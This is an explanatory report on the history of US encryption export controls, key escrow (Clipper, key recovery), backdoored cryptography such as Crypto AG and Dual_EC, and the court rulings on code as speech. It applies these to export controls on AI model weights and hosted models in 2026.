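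Export controls slowed adoption among ordinary users and businesses outside the United States, probably by a few years. The effect was largest where American companies dominated the market and customers wanted security, as in web browsers and office software. It was small for private email, which hardly anyone encrypted even when they could. Nobody has produced a reliable figure for the overall delay, and the agencies that might know how much intelligence it preserved have not published an estimate.

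There is little sign that the controls preserved an American lead. American companies kept dominating general-purpose software, but they had done so before encryption became a selling point, and the controls gave foreign rivals an opening. Brokat entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get from Netscape or Microsoft, and within about four years it had half the European market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of Brokat's revenue, and the company used its other products to expand into other kinds of electronic commerce, including in the United States.

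The United States was no longer clearly ahead in cryptography itself. When its standards agency invited designs in 1997 to replace DES, 10 of the 15 candidates came from abroad. The winning design, which became AES, was Belgian.

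## Could governments permit strong encryption and keep access for themselves?

In the 1990s the US government tried to let people use strong encryption without losing its own access. It proposed key escrow, later called key recovery, in which a third party keeps a copy of each user's key. The government first tried this with a chip for telephones in 1993, then by offering software companies easier exports in 1996. It had given up on both by the end of the decade.

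### How the Clipper chip worked

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone and its handset and encrypted calls with DES. Officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. Matt Blaze, who joined AT&T's Bell Laboratories soon afterwards, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative. The government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy many of the new devices. The White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993) presented this alternative, the Clipper chip, as a voluntary way to protect privacy while preserving wiretaps.

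The chip used Skipjack, an NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Trying every such key would take about 17 million times as long as trying every DES key. The government kept Skipjack secret so that nobody could use it in a product without the escrow feature. It let a few outside cryptographers examine the cipher, and they found no significant risk of a hidden weakness. One of them, Dorothy Denning of Georgetown University, later wrote *Key Escrowing Today* (1994) with Miles Smid, the official who managed the escrow programme. It describes how every chip had a serial number and its own 80-bit device key, which a computer split into two components.

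The first component was a random 80-bit number. The second recorded, bit by bit, whether the device key differed from the first. Combining the two recovered the key, but either one alone was consistent with every possible key, so a thief who stole one would have learned nothing about the key. Cutting the key in half would have been much less secure, because a thief with one half would have had only 40 bits left to find. One component went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, and the other to an office of the Treasury.

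For each encrypted call, the two devices agreed on a new session key. Each chip also sent a 128-bit Law Enforcement Access Field containing the session key (encrypted with the device key), the chip's serial number, and a short checksum to reveal tampering. The chip encrypted the whole field with a "family key" that all Clipper chips shared. The receiving chip did not decrypt the call until it had a valid field.

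To listen to a suspect's call, investigators had to follow these steps:

1. They obtained legal authority for a wiretap, normally a court order, and intercepted the call.
2. A special computer used the family key to open the access field and read the serial number.
3. They sent both agencies a certification that named the device, the legal authority for the wiretap and its duration. A government lawyer confirmed that the wiretap was authorised.
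4. Two officers from each agency carried its component to the listening post on a disk.
5. The computer combined the components into the device key, used that to recover the session key, and decrypted the call.
6. When the authority for the wiretap expired, investigators erased the device key and sent the agencies confirmation.

### Why Clipper failed

In 1994 Blaze tested a related escrow device that the NSA had given him and showed that a user could defeat the escrow feature. The recipient's chip would still accept the message, but investigators could not use its access field. *The New York Times* put the story at the top of its front page.

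NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (1994) pointed out that Blaze's technique did not expose anyone's messages. It was also too slow for telephone calls, with a delay that Blaze's draft estimated at 28 minutes. NIST added that anyone who wanted to avoid government access would find it easier to use a different device or to encrypt the call a second time.

This was a reasonable answer to Blaze, but it left a larger problem. If criminals could easily use something else, Clipper would help the police only if it became so common that people used it without thinking. That was unlikely, because Clipper required special hardware at a time when software was making encryption almost free, and AT&T's device cost more than $1,000. No other company brought a full product to market. Early in 1993 officials had planned to buy 9,000 of the devices for about $9 million, probably with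 money from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. Blaze writes in *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a note to a photograph of the device, that the government was the only major customer and left most of its units unopened in storage for over ten years. He thinks his paper may have hastened Clipper's end, but that Clipper would have failed anyway.

### The bargain of 1996

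The government's next attempt relied on its power over exports. On 1 October 1996 the Clinton Administration offered a two-year period in which companies could export products with 56-bit keys and no key recovery, if they committed to developing and selling products with key recovery. Each company had to submit a plan with milestones, and the government would renew its permission every six months if the company met them. Companies could export products with key recovery at any key length. Americans would remain free to use any encryption within the United States.

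CIA director John Deutch had helped to set these terms. Vice President Al Gore had asked him to reduce the harm to law enforcement, and Deutch (1996), in *Modifications to Encryption Proposal*, responded with a "tougher approach" that included the six-month licences and an NSA review of each product.

The details appeared that December in the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), the rule that moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list. Officials with legal authority had to be able to obtain the plain text "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". A company could act as its own key holder if it met the bureau's security requirements. After the deadline, companies could still support their existing 56-bit customers and sell them a limited number of extra copies.

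At first the bargain seemed to work. Within eight months, 37 companies, including some of the country's largest hardware and software makers, had filed plans. Litt told a House subcommittee that a consensus in favour of key recovery was emerging in much of the world (*Testimony of Robert S. Litt Deputy Assistant Attorney General Concerning Encryption*, 1997).

But filing a plan took little effort, and companies could start exporting before they had built anything. Their customers also had little use for the product the government wanted. Investigators wanted access to stored files, telephone calls and web connections. A business may want a spare key to its files in case an employee loses the original, but it has no reason to want one for a call or web connection, because the two devices can agree on a new key if the first fails.

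The reward was also losing its value, since the EFF's machine broke 56-bit DES more than five months before the deadline. At the end of that year the export bureau, then called BXA, dropped its requirements for plans, six-month reviews and a named key holder. After being renamed BIS, the bureau deleted its licence category for key recovery because the category was obsolete.

### The experts' objection

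Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Diffie, Rivest and Blaze, set out the technical case against key recovery in 1997. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) updated it in *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, arguing that the danger came mainly from what governments required, whatever the design. Governments wanted access that was hidden from the user, covered almost all encryption and took no more than two hours at any time of day.

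Each of these requirements removed a safeguard. If key recovery is hidden, the person with the strongest reason to notice misuse never learns that a key was recovered. If the key must be available within two hours, a company cannot keep its spare in a bank's safe deposit box. It needs a network connecting key holders to many police agencies, and somebody has to secure that network too. If the system covers almost everything, it has to work across thousands of products and institutions, any of which may introduce errors.

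A store of keys is also worth far more to a thief than any single key in it. A thief who wanted to read the messages of a thousand companies would normally have to attack each one, but if the companies shared a key holder, the thief could steal all their keys from it. Bribing or blackmailing one of its employees might be enough. Some schemes would also have stored the keys people use to sign documents, so a thief could have forged contracts and payments.

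Critics replied that industry was already building key recovery products. Abelson and colleagues answered that these served narrow purposes, such as recovering a company's own files, and did not show that a system on the government's scale could be safe. The export rules tested whether officials could get a key, which is much easier than ensuring that nobody else can. The experts did not weigh the risks against the benefits to the police, but they thought supporters of key recovery should have to show that the benefits were greater.

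All eleven reunited, with four new colleagues, after FBI director James Comey and British prime minister David Cameron called for access to encrypted messages and devices. *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) concluded that the risks had grown. Many services had adopted forward secrecy, which means making a new key for each session and deleting it afterwards. A thief who breaks in today then cannot read last year's messages, but escrow would require someone to keep the means of reading them. Modern software often uses the same temporary key to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it, so anyone who obtained that key from escrow could forge messages as well as read them.

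The 2015 report also raised the question of who would hold the keys to products used worldwide. German and French organisations would probably not choose a product that the US government could open over a local one that it could not. If a British company's messaging service had users in China, the Chinese government could demand access on the same grounds as the British government.

### The case that secure access is possible

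Supporters of escrow thought careful procedures could deal with most of these risks. Denning and Smid compared Clipper's split keys to a bank vault that opens only when two people enter their combinations, so no single person could obtain a device key. The officers who held the components had no machine for decrypting calls, and the agencies stored the disks in double-locked safes. The Justice Department would check that every release matched an authorised wiretap.

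These serious precautions show that the experts' warning about a single theft did not apply equally to every design. But Denning and Smid did not assess how well the precautions would work, and the agencies had not yet released any components for a real investigation. The government also planned to replace the hand-carried disks with electronic transmission so that investigators could decrypt calls within two hours. That would have removed one of the system's best protections against a remote thief.

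Comey argued in 2014 that designing access into a product from the start was safer than improvising it when the police arrived with a court order. In 2018 Ray Ozzie offered a more specific proposal, which covered only locked phones. Ozzie had developed Lotus Notes, whose export edition gave the US government part of each key. Under his proposal, each phone would store its passcode, encrypted with the manufacturer's public key. Police who had seized a phone and obtained a warrant would send the encrypted passcode to the manufacturer to decrypt. Unlocking the phone this way would permanently freeze its contents, so nobody could use it to spy on the owner unnoticed.

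Ozzie's scheme avoids several of the problems with wiretaps. An attacker who stole the manufacturer's key would still need the phone, and the owner would probably find out. Ozzie also argued that phone makers already protect equally dangerous secrets, the keys that sign their software updates. Three years earlier, Abelson and colleagues had objected that a manufacturer running this kind of system would have to verify requests from thousands of police agencies around the world, and that thieves had already stolen signing keys from legitimate companies. An unlocking key would probably be harder to protect than a signing key, because the police would want to use it every day.

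The experts showed that government access adds risk, but they did not show that every form of access adds too much risk. Their objections are strongest against fast, secret access to everyone's communications, and weaker against slow access to a device that the police already hold. The police's need for access has also become clearer since the 1990s. Blaze argued in 2011 that investigators could usually find the plain text somewhere on a suspect's computers, but by 2020 officials were deciphering almost none of the encrypted communications they intercepted in criminal wiretaps.

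### Crypto AG, Dual_EC and the telephone companies

Intelligence agencies had meanwhile obtained access without telling users. In February 2020 *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines, in 1970. The company sold equipment to more than 120 countries, though never to the Soviet Union or China, and the agencies rigged much of it so that they could read the messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018.

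The access spread beyond the two owners. In 2020 the Dutch computer scientist Bart Jacobs described how the Netherlands and other European members of a secret alliance called Maximator had also exploited the weakened machines. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found the same year that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known of the weaknesses and benefited from them. These governments were on good terms with the owners, so the case does not show that built-in access always reaches an enemy. But the access spread even though few people knew of the operation, and a publicly announced system serving thousands of police agencies would be harder to contain. The customers also had no protection against the owners, who read the messages of allies as well as enemies.

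The case of Dual_EC, a method for generating random numbers, shows how an outsider can take over such access. Encryption software makes its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. NIST published Dual_EC, which the NSA had largely written, as part of a standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical structure whose points can be added together and multiplied by whole numbers. The generator holds a secret number s. It calculates the point sQ, outputs most of one of its coordinates as random data, and then calculates sP to get its next secret number.

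Anyone who knows a number d such that P = dQ can predict all the generator's later output. They first reconstruct sQ from the existing output, trying about 65,000 possibilities for the 16 bits left out. They then multiply sQ by d to get sP, which gives them the generator's next secret number. This is impractical without d. Two Microsoft researchers pointed out in 2007 that whoever chose P and Q could have chosen them so as to know d.

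The NSA has never confirmed that it knew d. But in 2013 *The New York Times*, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the agency had become the standard's sole editor and had worked to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Reuters then reported that RSA had accepted $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly adding a back door. NIST withdrew Dual_EC in 2014.

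In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual_EC with Juniper's own value of Q, and outside researchers found that an intruder had replaced that value in 2012. By changing this one number, the intruder, who presumably knew the matching d, could have decrypted traffic that passed through the firewalls.

Access that governments openly require has had similar problems. Abelson and colleagues describe how unknown attackers used the interception feature of a Vodafone telephone switch in Greece to tap about 100 people, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. When the NSA tested switches built to meet government wiretapping requirements, it found security problems in every switch submitted.

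A 1994 law requires US telephone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks. In October 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese hackers had reached the systems that several large companies used for wiretaps. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed in November that hackers linked to China had stolen call records, copied information related to court-ordered surveillance, and intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. In December CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys.

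The American breach is weaker evidence against escrow than it may seem, because the wiretap systems held no escrowed keys. The hackers also compromised the companies' networks more broadly, and the FBI and CISA did not describe the wiretap systems as how the hackers got in. But the companies were large and experienced, and had operated under the law for three decades. A rule that covered every messaging app would depend on many firms with fewer resources.

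### Who controls the override

Escrow offered better protection against thieves than export-grade encryption did. A Clipper user had 80-bit protection against everyone who could not obtain both components of the device key, whereas anyone with enough computing power could break a weak product. Escrow would have given people the capability that export controls withheld, but the state would have kept an override, so a user's safety would have depended on who controlled that override and what rules bound them.

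Clipper's rules placed a great deal of trust in the executive branch. The White House had promised that two independent bodies would hold the key components and that investigators would bring them the court order. But both agencies it chose answered to the president, as did the Justice Department, which sponsored and audited the system. The 1994 procedures required the agencies to release the components when they received a certification. A court still had to approve an ordinary criminal wiretap, but no judge controlled either component. Investigators with a device key could also have decrypted any earlier calls they had recorded from that device, unless they followed the rules or the decryption machine prevented it.

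Keeping one component in a court would have made abuse harder, but it would not have protected users if a later government changed the law on who could be tapped, because the keys would already have been in storage. Leaving the keys with companies, as the 1996 bargain allowed, exposes users to any government that can compel those companies to hand them over. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering British users its strongest encryption for cloud storage, after *The Washington Post* reported that Britain had secretly ordered the company to provide access to data protected this way from users anywhere in the world.

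## What did the courts decide, and do their rulings protect AI model weights?

In the 1990s an engineer, a graduate student and a law professor each sued the US government, arguing that its rules on exporting encryption source code, the human-readable form of a program, violated their right to free speech. The government's own lawyers had raised similar objections in 1978. The engineer lost. The student won, but the ruling soon lost its legal force. In the professor's case, the court agreed with him on the free-speech principle but did not decide whether the rules were lawful. The Supreme Court never took up the question. Lawyers now cite these cases both for and against a First Amendment right to publish AI model weights.

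### Karn: the same code in a book and on a disk

In 1994 Phil Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that includes printed source code for several ciphers. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and needed no licence. Karn then asked about a disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition. It reasoned that the disk stored each program in its own file, ready for a computer to turn into working software, whereas a reader of the book would have to type the code in or scan it. PGP's supporters soon showed that scanning took effort but no special skill.

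Judge Charles Richey, of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., ruled against Karn in March 1996. He held that the Arms Export Control Act barred courts from reviewing decisions to put items on the Munitions List. On the First Amendment claim, he assumed that the code was speech but upheld the restriction because the government was concerned with what the code could do on a computer rather than any idea it expressed. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to such rules, upholding them if they serve an important government interest and do not restrict much more speech than necessary.

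In January 1997 an appeals court sent the case back to the lower court because commercial encryption had just moved to the Commerce Department's export control list. The case ended without another constitutional ruling after the government stopped restricting exports of most published source code in 2000. Richey's decision never bound other judges, but later courts often used similar reasoning about what code does.

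### Bernstein: a victory that the court withdrew

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, designed an encryption system called Snuffle. It turned a hash function, a type of algorithm the export rules did not restrict, into a restricted cipher. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish the source code and the paper describing it. After he sued in 1995, the department conceded that the paper was not a munition but continued to restrict the code.

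Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, comparing it to mathematical and musical notation. That December she held that the State Department's licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, and in 1997 she reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department rules that replaced it. She also thought object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, was a protected language because it still contained the text of the source code.

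In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, upheld her decision two to one. The majority wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations". It explicitly left object code out of its ruling. The government argued that it was regulating what the code did, but the majority replied that source code is still useful to readers even though computers can also use it. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for encryption, so restricting its export did not single out expression.

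The panel objected mainly to how licensing worked. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export would conflict with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline. Applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

This decision had legal force for less than five months. In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so no court has to follow it. The government loosened its rules in January 2000, before the larger group had ruled, and the case returned to the district court. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, eventually representing himself. In October 2003 the judge dismissed the case and told him to come back if the government made a concrete threat to enforce the rules against him. Two papers give accounts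 that don't fit this history. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, write that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it.

### Junger: protected, but how strongly?

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 1997 the Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence but needed one to post most of the programs. A district judge ruled against him the following year, finding that source code was more like a device than an explanation of how a device works.

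In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange "information and ideas about computer programming". But it applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted that national security could outweigh the programmer's interest. The court did not decide whether national security outweighed that interest in this case. The rules had changed three months earlier, so it sent the case back for the district judge to consider the new ones.

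Of the three cases, only Junger's still binds other courts, and only in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. It was also a much smaller victory than Bernstein's, because the Sixth Circuit did not find any export rule unconstitutional.

### Corley and the limits of "code is speech"

The government can sometimes restrict a program even when the First Amendment applies to it, so "code is speech", as campaigners often summarise these cases, is too broad. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), eight film studios used a 1998 copyright law to sue Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, for posting DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that the First Amendment applied to DeCSS. It still upheld an order that barred Corley from posting the program or linking to it, because the law targeted the program's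 ability to unlock films and not the information it gave to readers.

A programmer can therefore persuade a court that code is speech and still lose. Mark and Scher list several other cases that the government won. In 2008 a judge let prosecutors proceed against an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software, although the engineer argued that code was speech. In 2022 another appeals court rejected a challenge to the copyright law that Corley had broken. Courts have also upheld restrictions on computer files for making guns at home. In one respect, these gun files are more like model weights than encryption is, because a design file is mostly instructions for a machine. The courts in these cases disagreed about whether the software was speech, but they upheld the restrictions because they thought the government had good reason to control what the software did.

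The legal scholar Orin Kerr, whom Rozenshtein quotes, objected to the Sixth Circuit's reasoning. He argued that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to let people take one apart, but that does not make the padlock speech. If every object that people can learn about by examining it counted as speech, the First Amendment would cover almost everything. This is a good objection to the court's wording but a weaker one to its result, because programmers do read source code to learn methods they can use elsewhere, while few people buy padlocks to study them.

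### Are weights more like source code or object code?

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) still considered it unclear in October 2026 whether AI model weights are speech.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that model weights generally are not protected. Engineers load weights into a computer to calculate the model's response to an input, not to communicate with one another. A typical model has billions of these numbers, and even an expert would learn almost nothing from reading them without running the model or analysing it with other software. Rozenshtein therefore compares weights to object code, which the Ninth Circuit panel declined to protect. He thinks the readable code that trains a model, and the research behind it, have a much better claim to protection. Mark and Scher reach the same conclusion.

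In one way, the case for protecting weights is even weaker than the case for protecting object code. Judge Patel thought object code deserved protection because it is a translation of something a programmer wrote. A training program adjusts a model's weights automatically, and the model's developers do not choose the individual numbers or know what most of them represent.

But unlike object code, a trained model has no readable version that someone could publish instead. A programmer who cannot publish object code loses little, because the source code conveys the same ideas better. The training code does not reveal what a model learned, so researchers studying how the model works internally need the weights themselves, and they need to share them so that others can check their results. Unreadability alone also does not settle whether weights are protected. The Second Circuit remarked in *Corley*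 that a novel written in ones and zeros would still be a novel, and it asked whether code conveys information to people, however few can read it.

Rozenshtein considers a version of this objection, that the raw output of a seismograph is also unreadable, yet the First Amendment may well protect scientific data. He answers that people mainly use weights to run a model, not as a record of facts. That seems right for a frontier model, which most people would download to use. It is less convincing for a small model that a university releases for other researchers to examine. A court could protect that release without recognising a general right to publish weights, and Rozenshtein allows for exceptions, such as for someone who distributes weights to protest AI regulation.

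Other arguments start from what language models produce. An article in Lawfare argues that the models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be "pure speech", though it acknowledges that this is contestable. If they are pure speech, restrictions on them would face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling interest and a rule that fits it closely. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), sent to a Commerce Department agency studying open-weight models, likewise argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict their publication and use.

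The encryption cases offer little support for the "pure speech" argument. The Ninth Circuit panel protected source code because of what a reader could learn from it. It did not ask whether the messages people later encrypted with the program would be speech, though many plainly would be. On that reasoning, model weights would not count as speech merely because the model can write essays.

The argument is stronger as a defence of users. Rozenshtein points out that the government could not ban a video game just because the object code on the disc is not itself speech, since the ban would stop people from playing the game. A ban on publishing weights might similarly violate the rights of people who could not otherwise use the model. But he counters that most people use models through a company's servers and do not need the weights. That reply would be much weaker if the government also restricted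 hosted access to the model.

Lawyers also disagree about how much protection a model's output deserves. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that it is speech and not conduct. Salib argues that speech is protected only if its speaker is, and that a model is not a protected speaker. But Salib accepts that the First Amendment gives some protection to the tools people use for speaking and listening. The Supreme Court protected such tools in 1983, when it struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, although paper and ink are not themselves speech. Users therefore have a plausible First Amendment claim even if the weights are not speech.

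### When the danger is what a model tells people

A court that treated weights as speech would still have to decide which test to apply. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that restrictions on transmitting weights target models' dangerous capabilities, not anything the weights express. Courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions on source code, which expresses far more than weights do. If a court accepted the argument about weights, the restrictions would need to pass only intermediate scrutiny.

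This reasoning works well for a model that can break into computers on its own, but less well when the danger is information. The government restricted encryption programs because they scrambled messages, whatever the messages were about. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon is dangerous because of what it says. A licensing office would have to test the model by asking it questions and judging the answers, which looks more like regulating content. Mark and Scher think preventing a model from giving such instructions is closer to banning conduct, but they admit that a court might disagree and apply strict scrutiny.

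Mark and Scher believe the government could meet even that standard, relying on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case, the Supreme Court let the government prohibit an American group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two foreign organisations it had designated as terrorist. The government did not have to prove that the training would lead to an imminent attack. Mark and Scher conclude that the government could similarly restrict weights to prevent future harm. The comparison is weaker than they suggest, because the case concerned help given directly to known terrorist groups, and the Court said the law left people free to speak independently on any subject. Someone who posts weights for anyone to download is not working with a terrorist group, even if a terrorist might download them.

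The government would face an even heavier burden if it banned publishing information outright. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two of the justices in the majority would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a district judge found a threat serious enough and temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher use these cases to test a plan to classify AI research, which would restrict papers as well as models. They think the government would need hard evidence of danger, which it had for nuclear weapons.

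### What a licensing scheme would need

A court could also strike down a licensing scheme without deciding exactly how much protection weights deserve, by looking at how officials make their decisions, as the Ninth Circuit panel did. The Supreme Court developed the relevant rules in cases about film censors, parade permits and adult businesses. Mark and Scher derive four safeguards from them for a scheme that licenses speech:

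- The law sets clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
- Officials decide promptly.
- An applicant can take a refusal to court.
- The government has to justify the refusal.

In the panel's view, the rules that Bernstein challenged lacked all four. Officials judged applications by national security and foreign policy, a standard that could justify almost any refusal. Because the rules set no firm deadline, officials could also block a program indefinitely without formally refusing it, which left the applicant with no decision to appeal. Sun was similarly unable to sell its Russian encryption software while the Commerce Department's review stayed open.

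In a 2002 case about permits for rallies in Chicago's parks, the Supreme Court excused schemes from the strictest requirements if they are neutral about content and regulate only the time, place or manner of speech. But it still required standards definite enough to guide officials and allow a court to review their decisions. Mark and Scher, who cite the case, therefore go slightly too far when they say that such schemes need none of the safeguards above.

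These requirements can apply even when the licensed object is not speech. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a mayor's unlimited discretion over which newspapers could put vending boxes on the pavement, because a newspaper that needed a permit every year might avoid criticising the mayor. A developer that needs a licence for each new model is in a similar position. A court would have to find that licensing weights is closely enough connected with expression, but the connection is at least arguable, since people use language models to write, read and research.

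Vagle argues that any regime for licensing weights should have First Amendment protections whether or not weights turn out to be speech. This is sensible advice, because a scheme without such safeguards may collapse if the courts decide that weights are protected, as the encryption rules nearly did in 1999. If the courts decide that weights are unprotected, the government will have lost little by publishing its standards and keeping to deadlines.

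The safeguards would have some drawbacks. A published standard may tell an adversary which capabilities worry the government most, and officials who have to decide quickly may approve a model whose dangers they have not found. But long delays would cause problems too. Developers replace their best models within months, so a 90-day review could take up much of the time in which a model is worth releasing.

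Current practice falls well short of these standards. Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* in October 2026 that the administration had not published its framework for AI models and that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Access to the courts is also limited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which now governs the Commerce Department's controls, exempts them from the law under which courts normally review federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers under the Act or violated the Constitution, but it cannot challenge a decision only because it was unreasonable.

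### Hosted access and the Legion lawsuit

Users of a hosted model never receive its weights, so the arguments about publishing code apply only indirectly. The first question is whether the company has exported anything. This question arose in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone.

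Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the export rules supported this order. The deemed-export rule applies only to the "release" of technology or source code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access was not a release, because it did not reveal the technology. It also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. A person who sends Fable a question gets an answer but does not see the weights or source code.

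The government's best reply is probably that access does give outsiders some of the technology, because they can copy a model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing it. Harvard Law Review responds that people can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code. Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. But the order covered all use of the two models, not just answers of that kind.

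If the government argues that weights are like object code in order to deny them First Amendment protection, a developer could reply that the exclusion for object code applies, so giving weights to a foreign employee in the United States is not a deemed export. The government could try to avoid this by classifying weights as technology instead of software, and according to the Harvard Law Review, handing over weights would probably count as a release of technology. Neither argument would help the government much with customers who only ask the model questions.

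One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the court to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic did not join the suit.

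Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, rather than a right to publish code, and argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials". Congress exempted such materials from the President's powers under a separate law on economic emergencies, to protect the free exchange of information. That exemption could matter if a future administration used the emergency law to restrict hosted models, but the export statute on which the order relied has no such exemption.

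The court never ruled on any of this. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, a week after Legion sued (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Legion then dropped the case, according to its law firm, Spencer Fane (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the suit was really about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

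No evidence shows that the lawsuit caused the government to relent, and Anthropic was already negotiating with it. The order lasted only eighteen days, too short for most lawsuits to reach a judgment. The rules also changed before Bernstein's and Junger's cases were over, though each at least obtained an appeals court opinion. A customer that loses access to a model for a few weeks may suffer serious harm and still have no ruling to rely on if the government issues another such order.

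## Why were the controls relaxed, and what stayed in force?

The US government loosened its encryption export rules in stages between 1996 and 2000, though no court had forced it to. By the end, companies could sell encryption with keys of any length to most foreign customers. They still had to show most products to the government first, and a lighter version of the system remains in force, although people often describe these changes as the end of the controls.

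### The steps from 1996 to 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. The law normally required Commerce to consider whether comparable products were available abroad, but Clinton suspended that requirement for encryption in Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996). He declared that exports could harm national security even if comparable products were available abroad, and that courts could not examine foreign availability without exposing classified information. The order also gave the Justice Department a vote on the committees that reviewed licences. It directed officials to control encryption software for what it could do, regardless of any information it conveyed, which was the argument the government was using to defend its rules in court. In an accompanying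 memorandum, Clinton directed that encryption should return to the Munitions List if Congress passed a new export law that did not maintain adequate controls.

The larger changes began in September 1998, when the government made permanent its temporary permission to export 56-bit products and stopped demanding key-recovery plans in return. US companies could now send encryption of any strength to their foreign subsidiaries, except in seven countries that the government accused of sponsoring terrorism. Banks in 45 countries could already buy encryption of any strength. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President* (1998), insurers, health organisations and online merchants in those countries gained the same right, but drug manufacturers and arms dealers did not. That December, a rule in the Federal Register (1998) created License Exception ENC, which lets companies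 that meet its conditions export encryption without applying for a licence. ENC is still the main licence exception for encryption.

The same month, the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to stop controlling all encryption with keys of up to 56 bits and mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits. But they also agreed to start controlling mass-market software above 64 bits, which their lists had previously exempted. The US government's statement, reproduced in USIS Washington File's *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision* (1998), welcomed the end of "a significant loophole". In the IAB's *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998), two bodies that oversee internet standards deplored the change. The Australian civil-liberties group EFA pointed out that public-domain software stayed exempt, apparently including the free version of PGP.

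US officials announced the most important change on 16 September 1999, and it took effect on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) set the following conditions for exports outside the seven countries.

| Item | Private customers | Foreign governments |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-market products, up to 64 bits | One review | One review |
| "Retail" products, any key length | One review | One review |
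| Other products, any key length | One review | Licence |
| Published source code | Notice only | Notice only |

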